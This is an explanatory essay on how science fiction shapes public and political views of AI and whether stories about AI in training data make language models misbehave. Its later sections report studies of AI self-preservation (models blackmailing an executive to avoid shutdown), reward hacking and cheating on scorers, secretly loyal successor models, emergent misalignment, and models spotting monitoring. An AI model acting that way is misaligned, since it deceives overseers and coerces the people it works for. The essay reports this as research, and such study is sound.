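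Science fiction may influence what people can picture more than what they expect. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) is based on interviews with 60 students in Budapest, half of them interviewed before ChatGPT's release and half after. None was studying science or engineering, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. The interviewers asked the students to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, and asked separately what they thought would happen.

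Many students could describe the bad future immediately, often by naming a film. Many thought first of *The Terminator*, and one answered, "Like the Matrix!" They found the good future much harder to describe. They mentioned better healthcare or less dangerous work but seldom said what living in such a world would be like. Most didn't treat the films as predictions, though they thought milder versions of the same problems could be real.

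Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and attribute it to the supply of frightening stories. They may be right, but interviews can't show what caused the gap. Disasters may be easier to describe than good lives, whatever people have watched, because a disaster provides a plot. Pintér (2026) reviewed earlier research and concluded that science fiction's influence on public views of AI and robots is complex and depends heavily on context.

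#### Hopes and fears in surveys

The public was already anxious about AI before today's chatbots. For the 2019 paper "Scary Robots", Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal surveyed the British public on eight common ideas about AI, four hopeful, such as longer lives, and four fearful, such as an uprising. Only two, that AI would make life easier and that it would extend life, excited more people than they worried. A quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots, which looks like the influence of films, although people also know robots from toys and factories.

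The Pew Research Center has asked Americans several times whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said yes was 37 percent in 2021, 38 percent in December 2022 and 52 percent in August 2023. In June 2025 it was 50 percent, while only 10 percent were more excited than concerned.

*The Terminator* can't explain the jump between the second and third polls, because it was just as famous in 2021. Between those polls, millions of people began using ChatGPT and prominent researchers started warning about AI in public. Old films may still have influenced what people pictured when they heard those warnings. Pew's question doesn't measure that, and someone who worries about losing a job to AI gives the same answer as someone who worries about Skynet.

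### *WarGames* and a presidential directive

In the 1983 film *WarGames*, a teenager looking for new computer games has his computer dial one telephone number after another. The computer connects to a military machine that runs war simulations and can launch America's nuclear missiles. He asks to play "Global Thermonuclear War", and officers mistake the simulation for a Soviet attack.

President Ronald Reagan saw *WarGames* at Camp David, according to KCRW's *The Secret History of Cyber War*, which introduces Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*. On 8 June 1983, at a White House meeting with cabinet members and congressmen, Reagan put down his notes, described the plot in detail and asked, "Could something like this really happen?" MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* quotes Kaplan's account of the meeting.

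According to Kaplan, Reagan put the question to General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Vessey looked into it and reported about a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984, fifteen months after the meeting, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145) on the security of government telecommunications and computers. The directive warned that foreign countries were already exploiting such systems and that terrorists and criminals could too.

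#### Was the weakness real?

Specialists had known for years that outsiders could break into computers over a network. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, warned about it in 1967, and a Pentagon task force he led repeated the warning in 1970. Kaplan reports that the screenwriters consulted Ware because they weren't sure their plot was plausible. Ware told them that even a military computer that was supposed to be closed might have a way in, because some officers wanted to work from home. So the film's most important technical premise came from an expert, and it got a president's attention after his official warnings had achieved little for years.

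The false attack also had a precedent in November 1979, when data from a training exercise got into the live warning system at NORAD, the command that watches for missiles aimed at North America. Screens showed a massive Soviet strike. Officers checked other sensors, which detected no missiles, and recognized the mistake within minutes.

But in the film a computer nearly launches the missiles by itself, which no American computer could do, because a launch required human crews. Viewers could not tell from the film that the break-in was possible but the most frightening part, a launch by the computer alone, was not.

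The film led Reagan to ask Vessey whether outsiders could reach important military computers. Reagan didn't need to accept anything in the film, because Vessey could investigate and his inquiry provided the evidence. If Vessey had found that outsiders couldn't reach those computers, the film would have been no reason to doubt him.

Congress came closer to using the film itself as evidence. A 1984 House committee report on computer crime called the film's portrayal of automatic dialling realistic. The committee was right, but it also had a real case from 1983, when a group of young Milwaukee hackers who called themselves the 414s got into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory.

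Kaplan's account is good evidence that the film prompted Vessey's inquiry, but the film's influence on NSDD-145 is less certain. Other things, including the 414s, could have influenced officials over the fifteen months. NSDD-145 also replaced President Jimmy Carter's 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. Officials might well have written something similar later without the film.

Even a warning about a real weakness can lead to a disputed remedy. NSDD-145 gave the National Security Agency a leading role in protecting civilian government computers as well as military ones. Members of Congress objected to giving an intelligence agency that much power, and the Computer Security Act of 1987 moved responsibility for most civilian systems to the National Bureau of Standards.

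### President Biden and the Entity

A more recent story about a president and a film rests on much less evidence. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David, and that if Biden hadn't been worried about AI before, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. Its villain is an AI called the Entity, which escapes human control and sinks a submarine at the start of the film.

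Reed's remark is evidence that Biden saw the film and that an aide thought it had made an impression, but not that the order would have been different without it. The White House had published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, and Biden had joined a meeting with the heads of AI companies in May 2023. Nine days after the film opened in July, the White House announced that it was already developing an executive order.

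Reed also said that Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and heard what voice cloning could do. These demonstrated real technology, so they were better reasons for concern than the Entity. Showing that the film mattered would require evidence of a change after Biden watched it, such as a new provision in a draft of the order. Reagan at least asked a question, and an officer looked into it and reported back. Vance's remark about AI 2027 is even weaker evidence, since many people read things that never influence their decisions.

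### Stories in the training data

A story about AI can help shape a real AI, because developers train language models on enormous collections of text, including fiction about rebellious machines and essays about whether AI will kill everyone. By contrast, the melting point Vonnegut chose for ice-nine had no effect on how real water freezes.

This could happen during pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict how a text continues. Suppose 1,000 passages in the training data describe people trying to switch off an AI, and the AI resists in 700 of them. When continuing a similar scene, a model that reproduced those frequencies would have the AI resist 70 percent of the time. If the scene began "You are an AI assistant", the model would be writing its own actions in the scene.

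A developer could remove 600 of the passages in which the AI resists, which would leave 100 such passages out of 400, or 25 percent. It could also add 2,000 passages in which the AI cooperates instead, which would make the share 700 out of 3,000, or 23 percent. Real models combine what they learn in more complicated ways, and developers then train them further to behave as helpful assistants, a stage called post-training, so researchers have had to test whether either remedy works.

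In March 2025, Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, brought the idea wide attention with *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, published under his pen name, TurnTrout. He worried that training a model to predict arguments that powerful AI will have bad goals might make the model more likely to adopt such goals. He asked researchers to measure the effect in existing models, compare remedies on a small scale and, if the results justified it, persuade a large company to try them.

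Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a similar warning in his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology". He wrote that the many science fiction stories about AIs rebelling could shape a model's expectations about its own behaviour and lead it to rebel. He presented this as one of several ways training might go wrong, and didn't claim that it had caused a rebellion.

Anthropic had already seen a milder case with an early version of Claude Opus 4. According to the company's May 2025 report on the model, this version sometimes referred to "Jones Foods", a company invented for Anthropic's experiments on deceptive AI, apparently because text from those experiments had got into the training data. The model was repeating details from a fiction about itself, much as Marsh's students repeated the wrong capital of Finland.

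In an early experiment published in January 2025, Anthropic researchers trained models on invented documents that discussed Claude's supposed tendency to cheat for a higher score but contained no examples of it. The models then cheated more in some tests. Post-training similar to what Anthropic uses for its products removed the most severe behaviour.

#### An experiment with four versions of one model

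In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a model from scratch and compared them, varying how the training text portrayed AI. The model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and each version was trained on about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words, of ordinary text.

One version had the ordinary mixture. For another, the researchers removed about 9 percent of the pretraining documents by filtering out most discussion of AI, along with hostile fictional machines such as HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The remaining two versions had the ordinary mixture plus extra documents written by other AI models, which made up about 1 percent of the text. The extra documents showed AIs behaving badly for one version and behaving well for the other.

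The researchers then gave every version 4,174 questions, each of which described a situation and offered two actions. One question, based on a passage in AI 2027, asked the model to design its successor. It could give the successor the goals its developers had specified, or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The extra documents covered situations like those in about two-thirds of the questions. The researchers held back the remaining third to see whether the effect carried over to new situations. The versions chose the bad action this often:

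| Text about AI in training | Situations covered by the extra documents | New situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixture | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The bad examples raised the rate of bad actions only from 45 to 51 percent in situations like those in the extra documents, and made no difference in new ones. A model that guessed would also choose the bad action about half the time, so 51 percent doesn't show a strong preference for it. The good examples had a much larger effect, which carried over to situations the documents didn't cover.

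After post-training, and with a prompt asking the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version with good examples chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary version. Surprisingly, the version with bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on a lot of bad behaviour may represent it more distinctly, which makes it easier for later training to suppress. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm lasted.

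#### How much one novel could matter

The extra documents in these experiments came to about 5.5 billion tokens, the equivalent of some 40,000 novels of 100,000 words (roughly 130,000 tokens) each. One more story about a rogue AI will therefore probably not corrupt future models, especially as the training data already contains thousands of such stories.

Tice and colleagues also tried adding about 500 million tokens of good examples, equivalent to nearly 4,000 novels, in a short extra stage at the end of pretraining. After post-training, this version chose badly 15.2 percent of the time, almost as low as the 13.2 percent for the version that had received good examples throughout. A developer therefore doesn't need to retrain a model from scratch to use this remedy. The remedy reduced average scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

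Some people now write or collect stories for this purpose. A group called Hyperstition gave Tice and colleagues hundreds of thousands of stories about well-behaved AI, which the researchers used in part of their work.

#### Other explanations

The experiment doesn't show that science fiction is to blame. The filter removed factual discussion of AI as well as fiction, and the added documents included research papers, news articles and textbook chapters as well as science fiction and film plots. A safety researcher's description of how an AI might deceive its developers could influence a model as much as *The Terminator*, or more, because it is closer to the situations in the tests.

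The filtered version might also have done better because it had learned less about the dilemmas, not because its inclinations were better. Choosing between two written answers is much easier than carrying out a plan over hours with real tools, which a model of this size can't do. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they could train each version only once and that their post-training was simpler than that of leading companies. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner still calls self-fulfilling misalignment "pretty hypothetical".

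Models can also learn to misbehave without any stories about AI. Tice and colleagues discuss earlier work on "emergent misalignment", in which a well-behaved model trained on a narrow set of unsafe examples starts to behave badly in many other situations. The good examples Tice and colleagues used didn't prevent this. Training that rewards high scores more reliably than honest work could also teach a model to cheat. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote about fooling a scorer, and that motive doesn't require stories about rebellious machines.

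Some tests resemble thrillers so closely that a model may just be continuing the plot. In June 2025 Anthropic described a test in which a model handled a company's email, which showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Models from several companies threatened to expose the affair.

One result counts against the idea that the models were only playing a part. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail about 55 percent of the time when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, but 6.5 percent of the time when it wrote that it was in a test. If it had been acting out a story, it should have been at least as willing to blackmail when it thought the scene was invented. But it may have learned from its training data that AIs ought to behave well in tests, which would again be an effect of text about AI.

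#### Whether to stop telling the stories

Discouraging people from writing about dangerous AI would be the wrong response. Developers choose their training data, so they can filter out a text that people can still read. Persuading the public to stay silent would be much harder, and it would remove warnings that might prompt someone in government to ask whether a danger is real, as *WarGames* did.

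Removing every villain from the training data might not be the best way to train a model. In many of the good examples that Tice and colleagues used, an AI considers doing something harmful and decides against it, and a writer can't describe that decision without describing the temptation. Tice and colleagues see a stronger case for filtering some technical writing, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, because a model could use them to work out when people are watching.
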